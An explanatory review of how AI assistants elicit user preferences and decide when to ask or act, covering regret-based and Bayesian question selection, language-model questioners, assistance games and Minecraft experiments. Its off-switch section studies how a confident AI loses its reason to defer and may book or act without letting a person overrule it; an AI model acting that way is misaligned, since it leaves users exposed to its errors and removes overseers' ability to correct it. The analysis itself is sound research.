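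The right rule for an assistant depends on what it will do with the user model. If it will make a single booking from a known list, it makes sense to ask only about differences that could change that booking. An assistant that will book many trips can't foresee the options, so broad knowledge of the traveller is more useful. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) compared information gain with a rule that directly minimises errors in predicting the user's choice among randomly selected options. The two performed about equally well, but information gain took far less computation.

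### Guarding against the worst case

All the rules so far need probabilities. Minimax regret, which doesn't, can guide the choice of questions too. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define it in three steps:

- Pairwise regret is the most the user could lose by getting option *x* instead of *x*′: R(*x*, *x*′) = max over *u* of [*u*(*x*′) − *u*(*x*)].
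- Maximum regret is the loss from *x* against its most damaging rival: MR(*x*) = max over *x*′ of R(*x*, *x*′).
- Minimax regret is the maximum regret of the safest option: MMR = min over *x* of MR(*x*).

The system recommends the safest option and looks for a question that will reduce its maximum regret. Suppose again that the faster flight costs $150 more. Booking the cheap flight could leave a $90 traveller $120 worse off, and booking the faster one could leave a $10 traveller $120 worse off, so the minimax regret is $120. If the traveller answers without mistakes, the $150 question reduces it to zero whichever flight they pick. The $60 question may not, because if they agree to pay $60, both $30 and $90 remain possible, and the safest booking could still leave them $60 worse off. A system that judges each question by its worst answer would therefore ask the $150 question.

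In large problems, these systems often take a shortcut and ask about whatever most affects the current recommendation. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested this on decisions that unfold over many steps and reported a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions, which is fewer than one per unknown number in the reward function. Proving that the plan was nearly optimal took more questions, because the system had to rule out every remaining bad case.

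People struggle to compare options that differ in more than five or six features, so most of Braziunas and Boutilier's questions vary a few features and hold the others fixed. A few questions about complete options then put the results for different groups of features on a common scale.

One objection to judging a question by its worst answer is that this answer may be very unlikely. *UCP-Networks* (2013), which describes an earlier regret-based method, concedes that this approach may not always be appropriate.

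### Planning several questions ahead

Most systems apply these rules greedily, choosing each question as though it were the last. This can miss questions that are useful only together. In the flight example, when the faster flight costs $60 more, the $150 question is worth nothing on its own. But if the assistant asks it about two different routes and the traveller refuses both times, the $10 hypothesis becomes likely enough that the assistant should book the cheap flight. Asking both questions is worth $1.86 on average. *UCP-Networks* describes the same weakness in greedy regret reduction.

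Greedy selection loses less when the system chooses questions for the information they yield. Bıyık and colleagues prove a bound which implies that greedy questions yield at least 63% of the information in the best sequence of the same length. Pallone and colleagues show that greedy selection can be optimal for the whole sequence if the system can construct any options and the chance of a mistake depends only on which option is better. The logistic model doesn't meet the second condition, because it makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in value.

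Planning several questions ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With eight options, there are 28 possible pairs to ask about and nearly 500,000 ways to ask four of them in order, not counting the different answers the user might give. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in the Go program AlphaGo, to explore only the more promising sequences. The system repeatedly simulates the rest of the interview, using its current model of the user to predict answers. After each simulation, it records the reduction in uncertainty for each question in that sequence, and it runs more of the later simulations on sequences that reduced uncertainty more. After 300 simulations, it chooses the next question that had the largest average reduction.

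Wang and colleagues compared tree search with several other rules on 640 simulated interviews of two to eight questions. Tree search left less uncertainty than a greedy entropy rule in 408 to 466 cases, depending on how uncertainty was measured. They credit the improvement to long-term planning, but another result in the same experiment makes that less certain. A version of the entropy rule that looks two questions ahead did better than the greedy version in only 290 cases and worse in 350, on the measure both were designed to reduce. Tree search also had a different target from the entropy rules, the variance of the posterior, and the comparison included no greedy rule with that target, so part of its advantage may come from the target.

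Planning ahead helps when one question makes a later one more useful. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes a two-step task in which an assistant must give up some immediate benefit to find out what the user wants. A planner that worked out how each possible answer would change its next proposal succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for a one-step planner. A planner that looked two steps ahead without updating its beliefs in between succeeded only 55.5% of the time. The researchers designed the task to require planning, so the results don't show how often real interviews require it.

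Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained language models to play Twenty Questions by rewarding informative questions. They found that also rewarding the information from later questions can help when a question that reveals little at first makes better questions possible. In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses both survey questions and the people to ask. It selects greedily, and they prove that under standard assumptions this comes close to the best possible selection. For an assistant that asks a handful of questions about flights, a greedy rule is probably good enough unless every question looks worthless on its own.

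### Using what earlier users wanted

Every rule based on probabilities needs a prior, and the one in the flight example was assumed. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) learn the prior from earlier users. Their system, CAPE, decides how an AI assistant should word its answers to questions about medicine, mathematics, common sense and social situations. For each task it considers 15 preferences, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions. A typical user cares about only two to four of them, so when questions are picked at random, users mostly reply that they have no preference.

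CAPE first uses complete preference profiles from earlier users to learn which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples. When a new user arrives, the system asks five questions and updates its estimate of the whole profile after each answer, including preferences it never asks about. It chooses each question either by information gain or by a simpler rule, which picks the preference whose estimate is least certain, depending on which method did better in preliminary tests. A language model then writes a response to suit the estimated profile.

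In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who strongly does about humour, and the user who strongly doesn't about formal definitions. Across the four subjects, different answers to the same question led to different follow-up questions 39–62% of the time.

Bose and colleagues score the final responses on a scale where 0% is a response written with no information about the user and 100% is one written from the user's true profile.

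| Method | Questions asked | Score across the four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Language model prompted to ask informative questions | 5 | 18–31% |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask | 5 | 55–76% |
| Average profile of earlier users | 0 | 72–82% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77–87% |

Most of CAPE's large lead over prompted questioning comes from its access to earlier users' profiles rather than from better questions. A baseline that treated every new user as average scored 72–82% without asking anything, and CAPE's five questions added 4 to 6 percentage points to that. The prompted model, a fairly small one with 8 billion parameters, had no access to the earlier profiles.

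In a further test, CAPE asked its questions at random but still used everything it had learned about which preferences go together. It needed six questions to match what adaptive selection achieved with five. When it used the individual answers but ignored the links between preferences, its score stayed close to that of the average profile however many questions it asked.

All the users were simulated. They answered briefly, volunteered nothing and had fixed preferences, and a language model judged how well each response suited them. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences would be noisy, inconsistent and changing. Real users would also want things that aren't on the list of 15, and no rule for choosing among existing questions can discover those.

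## Asking in ordinary language

The traveller who would pay $150 to avoid a night in an airport never mentioned this preference, because the assistant only asked them to choose between pairs of flights. An open question, such as "What do you dislike about long journeys?", might have revealed it immediately. But the answer comes as a sentence, and it is much harder to build a response model for everything a traveller might say than for a choice between two flights.

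### What each kind of question asks of the user

| Kind of question | Example | What the user has to do | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two flights would you take? | Look at two options and pick one | At most 1 bit, with no reason given |
| Rating | How bad is a three-hour layover, from 1 to 5? | Put a feeling on a scale | At most 2.3 bits |
| Yes-or-no question | Do you mind changing planes? | Give a one-word answer | At most 1 bit, but about many flights at once |
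| Edge case | Would you spend a night in the airport to save $100? | Judge one unusual option | At most 1 bit, about a case the user may not have considered |
| Correction | "Like this one, but leaving later" | Look at one option and name a change | Which feature to change, and in which direction |
| Open question | What makes a journey unpleasant for you? | Work out what matters and put it into words | Possibly something missing from the user model |

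The limits in bits apply to bare answers. People who can type freely often add a reason, even to a yes-or-no question.

Ratings have five possible answers instead of two, but people use scales differently. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) asked 62 people to judge how open to interpretation various descriptions of school essays were. Their individual ratings on a five-point scale agreed only weakly (0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the average ratings closely matched the order produced when the same people ranked the descriptions in threes. An assistant with one user can't average across people, so it would have to learn how that person uses the scale. The same problem probably affects ratings of flights, although these were judgements about wording.

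Named levels may help a little. For their prompted baseline, Bose and colleagues told the language model to make its questions easy to answer by offering a 1–5 scale or options such as "brief", "moderate" and "detailed". But two people can still disagree about how long a brief answer is.

### Learning from corrections

A correction gives more information than a choice, and it is easier to interpret than general conversation because it describes a change to something the user has just seen. Hirota, Yang and colleagues built a system that lets people correct a robot arm with comments like "move farther from the stove" (*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, 2025).

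The system learns what such comments mean before anyone uses it. It trains on pairs of recorded movements, each pair with a sentence describing how the second movement differs from the first. A neural network turns each movement into a point in an abstract space, and a language model turns each sentence into an arrow. Training adjusts both models until, for example, the arrow for "move faster" points from slower movements towards faster ones.

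The user then watches one movement, represented by the point φ, and comments on it. The arrow ψ represents the comment. The system treats the comment as if the user had chosen an imaginary movement at φ + ψ over the one shown, and trains its reward function on that choice using the logistic choice model.

The system also learns from the comments the user didn't make. Someone who mentions the stove could have mentioned speed instead, so they would probably value moving away from the stove more than a change in speed. The system therefore assumes they also prefer φ + ψ to the movements that other comments would have produced.

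Ten people tested this on a real robot that had to take a spoon from a hook above a stove while avoiding a pan. Each person gave 20 comments on single movements and made 20 choices between pairs of movements. Half the people started with comments and half with choices. After every five answers, they rated the movement that the system currently considered best. These ratings were significantly higher overall (in the statistical sense) with comments, and survey scores averaged 23.9% higher. Comments took 11.3% less time per question, even though people had to type them, mainly because they watched one movement instead of two.

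Comparisons did better on convenience. Eight of the ten people were satisfied with how convenient they were, compared with six for comments. The ratings for comments dipped between the fifth and tenth questions, which Hirota and colleagues attribute partly to the small sample. In a further study with ten other people, using information gain to choose which movement to show produced slightly better ratings than choosing at random, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

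In these studies, the robot could choose from only 32 recorded movements, and it could interpret comments only about the objects and features in its training data. Each comment had to name one change. A comment like "Be careful around that stove" would be useful information, but the system has no reliable way to turn it into an arrow.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

A general-purpose language model can interpret "be careful" without special training, and it can write its own questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this approach in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), calling it generative active task elicitation (GATE). They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is much weaker than the models of 2026.

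They chose three subjects on which people differ:

- which online articles a person would want to read
- when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread
- which strings of characters look like valid email addresses

The study had 388 participants, with roughly 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method. In the GATE conditions, GPT-4 questioned each person for up to five minutes, using edge cases, yes-or-no questions or open questions depending on the condition. Its instructions were to ask the most informative question it could, cover new ground, avoid jargon and not ask for too much at once. It didn't calculate information gain. Participants could answer at any length, and some volunteered distinctions. One participant, given the edge case of stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family, thought this was probably acceptable but added that stealing to get back at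 the corporation would not be.

Other participants instead spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. For articles, two further comparison groups labelled real articles as interesting or not. One group saw a random selection, and the other saw a selection that covered a wide range of topics.

Everyone then judged a set of held-out cases. GPT-4 read each person's answers, paragraph or labels and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. Li and colleagues measured how much probability it put on the person's actual judgment. On a second measure, methods scored higher if they improved the predictions early in the five minutes.

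GATE's questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons on the first measure and 7 of 10 on the second, and to no improvement in the rest. Yes-or-no questions were the most dependable. They beat paragraphs on all three subjects, although the study had too few participants to establish this for the bread question. Open questions worked especially well for articles, where the GATE methods significantly outperformed both kinds of labelling. For email addresses, only the edge cases improved predictions by a statistically significant amount over knowing nothing about the person.

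Written paragraphs about email addresses made the predictions slightly worse than having no information at all. This may have been chance, but some participants also wrote rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Asking about a specific example can reveal an exception that people overlook when they write a general rule.

Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding. To check whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's preferences, Li and colleagues compared their judgements of the test cases with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They found no effect.

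GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions, so when a method failed, the study can't show whether GPT-4 asked poor questions or misused useful answers.

### Putting the probabilities back

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that uses GPT-4 for language and a separate Bayesian model for the probabilities. This is an early result on an older model.

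GPT-4 first lists ten features that might affect whether someone reads a news article, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The ranking sets the prior over the features' weights, with more uncertainty for higher-ranked features. Combining two features at a time gives 45 hypothetical articles, which form 990 possible pairs. The Bayesian model picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into a question with two example articles. The user picks one, and the Bayesian model updates the weights using a particle filter and the logistic choice model.

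Handa and colleagues gave each participant five minutes of questions, then 15 choices between real *New York Times* articles. Each condition had 39 to 48 participants. They scored each method on how much and how early its predictions of those choices improved.

OPEN's questions did better than pairwise questions that GPT-4 chose on its own. The comparison was fairly well controlled, because GPT-4 had the same list of features and the Bayesian model made the predictions in both cases. But GPT-4 had no running record of how much each feature mattered and how uncertain that was. Suppose someone has chosen science over sport and politics over celebrity news. A system with such a record can detect that the user's preference between science and politics is still uncertain, and ask about that next. GPT-4 tended not to ask such follow-up questions, and one participant complained that it should have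 compared their previous choices with one another.

When both were given the same answers to OPEN's questions, the Bayesian model also made better predictions than GPT-4. Explicit probabilities therefore helped both in choosing the questions and in using the answers.

The wording mattered too. In another condition, participants saw OPEN's chosen comparison as a list of features and had to interpret it themselves. The predictions were significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

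When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open questions far outperformed both kinds of pairwise question. OPEN as a whole still did better because its Bayesian model more than made up for the difference. But that model could only process choices between two options, so nobody tested it with free-form answers. These results suggest that open questions collect more information and explicit probabilities make better use of it, but GPT-4 may simply have been better at learning from sentences than from a list of choices.

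Some participants found the open questions repetitive. One felt that the chatbot had ignored much of what they wrote, as though it had its own agenda. OPEN avoids some of this repetition, but it can't ask about anything outside its ten features.

### Training models to ask

GATE and OPEN gave GPT-4 instructions but no extra training. Several researchers have found that instructions alone are not enough. *Active Preference Inference Using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* reports that language models told to ask about preferences produce uninformative questions, so users must answer many of them. Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, found that models given incomplete requests tend to answer anyway or ask about something too narrow.

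A language model can learn to ask better questions if something scores them. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, do this by working backwards from a good final answer. They use three language models:

1. The Oracle reads a user's task and a description of that user, and writes an ideal answer.
2. The Roleplayer reads the same description and answers questions as the user would.
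3. The Questioner sees only the task and has to ask for whatever else it needs.

The score for a conversation is

score = log P(ideal answer | task, conversation)

This score is the logarithm of the probability that a language model would produce the ideal answer after reading the conversation. Suppose a vegetarian user wants a pasta recipe. Without knowing the user's diet, the model is unlikely to produce the Oracle's vegetarian recipe. A question about diet scores well because the reply makes that recipe much more likely, while a question about the user's favourite colour makes little difference. Like the value of information, the score is higher for questions that improve the outcome.

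Andukuri and colleagues generated 25,500 combinations of task and user and repeatedly trained the Questioner on the questions that raised the score. After two rounds, its final answers were preferable to the untrained model's on 72% of tasks.

That method learns only from good conversations. Dou and Liu (2025) also use bad ones in *TO-GATE*. For each task and user, they generate ten conversations, keep the ones with the highest and lowest scores, and train the model to make the high-scoring kind more likely and the low-scoring kind less likely. They train the final answer separately from the questions, because a model can ask good questions and then make poor use of the replies. With GPT-4 as judge, TO-GATE's answers beat the untrained model's 83% of the time, compared with 74% for their version of STaR-GATE. Removing the question training lowered TO-GATE's win rate by 5.65 percentage points,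 and removing the final-answer training lowered it by 2.12.

However, the judge, GPT-4, was influenced by the order of the two answers. TO-GATE won 90% of comparisons in one order and 76% in the other. For STaR-GATE, the order changed the result by 16 percentage points, more than the average difference between the two methods. Dou and Liu averaged over both orders to cancel this out, but GPT-4 may have other biases that averaging can't remove, such as favoring longer answers.

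*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) takes its idea from diffusion models, a type of AI that learns to generate images by removing noise from them. The method starts with a complete written profile of a user and deletes one piece of information at a time until nothing is left. At each step, a language model writes a question that would recover the deleted piece. The questioner then trains on these steps in reverse, learning to ask for the next missing piece of a partly empty profile. The order of deletion matters because the questions should go from general to specific, with a question about a listener's favourite genre coming before one about their opinion of a particular artist.

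Holter and colleagues describe another approach, from *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), that simulates how a conversation would continue after each candidate question and favors the questions that lead to accurate answers. It also trains the model to ask only when it needs to.

The evaluations of STaR-GATE, TO-GATE and the diffusion-inspired method used only simulated users. A simulated user has a complete profile to consult and never gets bored, so these results don't show that the trained models ask questions people can answer. Training also never rewards a question about something that no profile mentions.

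### Turning an interview into rules

GATE keeps the whole interview transcript, and a language model has to infer the user's preferences from it again for every decision. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, instead compress the interview into a short list of rules. Their system, CLIPR, starts with examples of the requests it will handle and the possible responses to each. A language model looks for differences between the responses that the conversation hasn't settled. If a request for a drink could be met with iced tea or hot coffee, it asks about temperature. When it judges that it has enough information, or runs out of questions, it writes the rules.

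One person told CLIPR that they always wanted cold drinks, preferably plain or lightly sweet, and no caffeine after 2 p.m. The resulting rules included serving drinks cold and avoiding caffeine after lunch. The user can read and correct such rules, which is useful here because the second is slightly wrong. It would rule out an iced coffee at 1 p.m. after a noon lunch, which the original instruction allowed.

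Unlike ordinary written profiles, CLIPR also has a procedure for revising what it has written. It tracks how often the user accepts its decisions. If accuracy in the latest batch falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average so far, a language model examines the failures and may ask the user another question. CLIPR adopts a revised rule only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged. This protects good rules against one misleading answer, but it could also make the system slower to adapt when a user's preferences really change. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume preferences stay stable.

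A study of 30 people aged 18 to 30 compared CLIPR with GATE and with CIPHER, which learns from users' corrections to its decisions. Each participant used all three systems, in random order. CLIPR and GATE began by asking up to five open questions about kitchen preferences. The systems then made decisions in 14 situations similar to the training examples and 41 that differed more, for example because they involved a new food or took place outside the kitchen.

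| System | Accuracy in familiar situations | Accuracy in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE | 69.5% | 85.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's lead over GATE was statistically significant in familiar situations, but Hyk and Saisubramanian report no significant difference between them in new ones. This is a little surprising, since general rules should be most useful in situations the interview didn't cover. CLIPR could also ask more questions when its accuracy dropped, so some of its advantage may come from extra information rather than from the rules. Participants rated it less effortful and less frustrating than the other two, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately.

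CLIPR scored 83%, 48% and 67% on three household-robot benchmarks with simulated users, while GATE scored 64%, 34% and 60%. Rules that one language model wrote often worked when another applied them.

The rules don't include weights, so "serve drinks cold" and "choose the healthier option" give no guidance when the only healthy drink is hot. Handa and colleagues found that OPEN predicted people's choices better with its learned weights than with only a ranking of the features.

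### Words that could mean several things

CLIPR's drinker used words with fairly clear meanings, but suppose the traveller asks for a "cosy" hotel. One person might mean a small family-run place, and another low lighting and a fireplace. The traveller may not know which they mean until they see some hotels.

Holter and colleagues call such descriptions "soft" and measure softness by how many interpretations they allow. Their 62 participants first explained how they would interpret descriptions of essays, then rated and ranked other descriptions for softness. Descriptions rated softer had also been interpreted in more ways (a correlation of 0.73). Participants then read conversations that clarified a description step by step. Softness ratings fell by an average of 1.94 points on the five-point scale when each reply made the meaning more specific. They rose by 0.73 when a reply introduced a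 new aspect and by 0.52 when it contradicted an earlier one.

Holter and colleagues' system, Attrify, estimates softness automatically. A language model writes ten ways to apply the description, and a formula measures how much they differ in meaning. These estimates correlated at 0.74 with the human ratings. If softness is high, Attrify asks a clarifying question. Otherwise, it proposes a small program that scores every essay for the described quality, and the user can accept, reject or refine the program. For "takes a clear stance", the program might look for a thesis statement in the first paragraph.

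In a second study, 32 people spent 15 minutes with Attrify and 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot that proposed programs after every message. Their ratings of the two systems didn't differ significantly. When asked which they would use again, 12 chose Attrify, 16 chose the chatbot and 4 had no preference. Most people with a preference picked the system they had used second. But the programs people accepted from Attrify included fewer near-duplicates, an average of 0.8 per person compared with 2.1 for the chatbot.

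More conversation didn't reliably make descriptions clearer. Within a topic, Attrify's softness estimate went up after 46% of replies and down after 48%. One participant began with "strong reasoning" and then asked for empirical evidence, credible sources and a discussion that tied the findings together. The system learned more about what the person wanted from each addition, but the estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100 because every new requirement could also mean several things.

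Participants accepted about nine in ten of the programs that both systems proposed. When Holter and colleagues ran the programs on 200 essays, they found that 63% relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave more than half the essays a score of zero. Many participants had probably approved a sensible description without checking what the program did, although some of the zeros may be correct because some qualities are rare. Holter and colleagues suggest letting users inspect the items that score highest. For example, a traveller shown the ten "cosiest" hotels could quickly spot that the program was only counting mentions of fireplaces.

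## When to ask and when to act

An assistant that can find a good question and word it clearly still has to decide whether to ask it. Asking takes the traveller's time and attention, and the fare may go up while the assistant waits for a reply. But a wrong guess can do much more harm, especially if the ticket is nonrefundable.

### The value of asking, minus its cost

To decide whether to ask at all, the assistant takes the question's value of information (VOI) and subtracts what the question costs the user:

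net value of asking = VOI(question) − cost(question)

If the best question has a net value above zero, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it acts.

In the earlier example, flight A costs $150 more than flight B and saves three hours. If the traveller values an hour at *v* dollars, A is worth 3*v* − 150 dollars more to them than B. With equal priors, the assistant would book B without asking. Asking the traveller to compare the two first is worth about $36, because the assistant then books whichever flight they pick. The table shows how that figure is calculated.

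| Value of an hour (*v*) | A's advantage over B | Chance of picking A | Average gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$120 | 0.018 | −$2.16 |
| $30 | −$60 | 0.119 | −$7.15 |
| $90 | $120 | 0.982 | $117.84 |
| Average of the three | −$20 | 0.373 | $36.18 |

Booking B without asking is a mistake only for the $90 traveller, who loses $120. An assistant that knew *v* would avoid this loss, saving $120 ÷ 3 = $40 on average, so no question about *v* can be worth more than $40. The comparison is worth $3.82 less because travellers sometimes pick the wrong flight, mostly $30 travellers who pick A.

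If the traveller would pay less than about $36 to avoid the interruption, the assistant should therefore ask. Travellers would usually pay far less than that to avoid glancing at two flights, but they might pay more to avoid a phone call at 3 a.m.

The assistant can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. If the traveller picks B, a second comparison of the same kind is worth nothing on its own, because the assistant would book B whatever the answer was. If they pick A, a second comparison is worth $5.63, because it might show that the first answer was a mistake. If each question costs $10, the assistant would therefore ask once and then book.

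Being able to undo a mistake makes asking less valuable. Suppose the traveller can switch flights after booking for a $15 fee and would always notice a wrong booking. The $90 traveller then loses only $15 if the assistant books B, and a question is worth at most $5, down from $40. Booking first and letting the traveller object may be more considerate. If the ticket is nonrefundable or the traveller doesn't check their email, a question could again be worth up to $40.

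All this requires a penalty for each question, in the same units as the value of the flights, and nobody knows exactly how large it should be for a particular person. Boutilier includes mental effort, time and computation in the penalty, and uses a fixed amount per question for simplicity, though the fifth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first.

### Asking as one action among several

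Comparing one question with acting immediately leaves out the questions that might follow. Boutilier includes them by treating the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a standard description of a problem in which somebody acts step by step without being able to see the true situation, and so has to work from probabilities. In preference elicitation it has four parts:

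- The hidden situation is the user's utility function, which Boutilier assumes never changes.
- The available actions are all the questions the system could ask and all the final decisions it could make.
- A question costs something and changes nothing except the system's probabilities, which it updates using the response model.
- A decision ends the process, and its reward is its utility to the user.

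Let *P* stand for the system's current probabilities. The value of being in that position, V(*P*), is the larger of two numbers:

- the value of deciding now = the highest expected utility of any decision, given *P*
- the value of asking = the highest value, over all questions, of −cost + γ × Σ P(answer) × V(*P* after that answer)

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes a later decision worth a little less than an immediate one. Unlike in the flight calculation, V appears on both sides of the equation, because the value of a question includes the option of asking another one afterwards.

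One of Boutilier's examples shows how much a greedy system can lose. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones (worth 0.9 to 1 each) and cares little for the other four (0 to 0.1). The system isn't told which two. It can choose a 50:50 gamble between any two neighbours, or a safe option worth 0.7 to 0.8. If it learns that the user loves the first outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best gamble is worth about 0.725 on average, less than the safe option's 0.75. A greedy system therefore asks nothing and takes the safe option, while one that plans ahead can identify the right pair and get about 0.95.

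Solving a POMDP exactly is impractical here because there are infinitely many possible utility functions. Boutilier approximated the values in advance, which took over three hours for a problem with four outcomes on a computer of the time. The system could then choose each action in a few hundredths of a second, but the approximation was rough, and the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

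### A goal that only the person knows

In Boutilier's formulation, the user never chooses a reply in order to teach the system something, though real users often do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game that allows for this, now usually called an assistance game. Its two players, a person and a robot, receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, but both know the prior over what it might be.

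The robot has the same reward as the person, so it does better by finding out what the person wants, and the person does better by helping it. Designers don't have to specify either behavior as a separate goal.

In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot watching this would learn only that they prefer paperclips, not by how much. If it started out treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its best guess for a paperclip would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 on their own work, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

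A person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot should infer from an action also depends on everything the person might have done instead. If a traveller picks an expensive flight to show how they feel about layovers, a system that assumes they are just choosing a flight will misjudge how much they would pay.

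### How confidence removes the reason to ask

An assistance game gives the robot a reason to let the person overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues work out how strong that reason is. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off. The advantage of deferring to the person is

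Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If the person never makes mistakes, they block exactly the harmful actions, so Δ can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either harmful or beneficial.

The same formula applies to a booking. Suppose flight A costs only $60 more than B and saves three hours, and the assistant can either book A or propose it and accept the traveller's decision. The table shows the advantage of proposing A over booking it, first for a traveller who never makes mistakes and then for one whose choices follow the logistic model used earlier.

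| Probabilities of $10, $30 and $90 | Traveller never makes mistakes | Traveller sometimes makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | $10.00 | $4.56 |
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | $0.30 | −$0.68 |

As the assistant becomes more confident that the traveller wants flight A, asking before booking helps less because the traveller has less to correct. If the traveller sometimes makes mistakes, asking eventually becomes worse than booking without asking, because the traveller is more likely to refuse a good flight by accident than to block a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what a person wants will defer to that person only if they are perfectly rational.

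A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates their preferences and the robot estimates utilities from them. The conclusion is similar: if the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original result to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and criticises the original's assumptions of bell-curve beliefs and logistic mistakes as typically unrealistic.

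However, a system can be confident and wrong. In the earlier example, the traveller's dislike of nights in airports made the assistant almost certain, wrongly, that *v* was $90. Given two daytime flights, that assistant prefers the one that costs $200 more and saves three hours, although those hours are worth only $30 to the traveller.

The assistant calculates that asking first has no value, because a refusal wouldn't change its decision. If the traveller refused the expensive flight, the assistant would treat the refusal as a probable mistake and still estimate that the flight was better by about $11. So it books without asking, and the traveller loses $170. If it had asked, the traveller would almost certainly have refused, and accepting that answer would have avoided the loss.

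The system's calculation of whether to ask is meant to protect the user, but it depends on the system's model of the user, so it fails when that model is badly wrong. Keeping some probability on the possibility that none of the system's hypotheses about what the user wants is right would help, although it is hard to say how much. Designers can also add rules that don't depend on the model, such as always confirming a nonrefundable purchase and always accepting a refusal. These rules produce some needless questions, which seems reasonable when a mistake would be serious and permanent.

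### Assistance games at a larger scale

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the block-building game Minecraft (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). A person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

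An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing. It had to learn to predict the person's plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, and at first most of the blocks it placed were wrong. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the reward from each move, and a tree search uses those predictions to choose the assistant's moves.

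Laidlaw and colleagues first tested both methods on houses that neither assistant had seen in training. In place of a person, they used a program trained to imitate human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of the standard method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
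| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions real players needed. The players rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation and nearly as helpful as a human expert.

The assistant starts with work that needs little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it. It also learns from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke a single block, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

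This is good evidence that a system can act sensibly while unsure of the goal, at least in a game where mistakes are easy to undo. Removing a wrong block takes one action, so guessing and watching for a correction is often better than waiting. The assistant also can't ask a question in words, because it can only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing. An assistant that buys tickets would need to be much more cautious about guessing, and the experiment doesn't test whether this method would make it more cautious.

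### Do language models know when to ask?

Most current assistants are language models that don't explicitly calculate the value of a question. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether they still ask at the right times. In one type of task, a group is choosing an apartment, and one member's preference between two options is missing. The model should ask about it only if the answer would change which apartment is best, and otherwise choose the best apartment. Other tasks leave the group's objective open. Still others set requirements that no option can meet, and in these the model should propose the cheapest permitted change.

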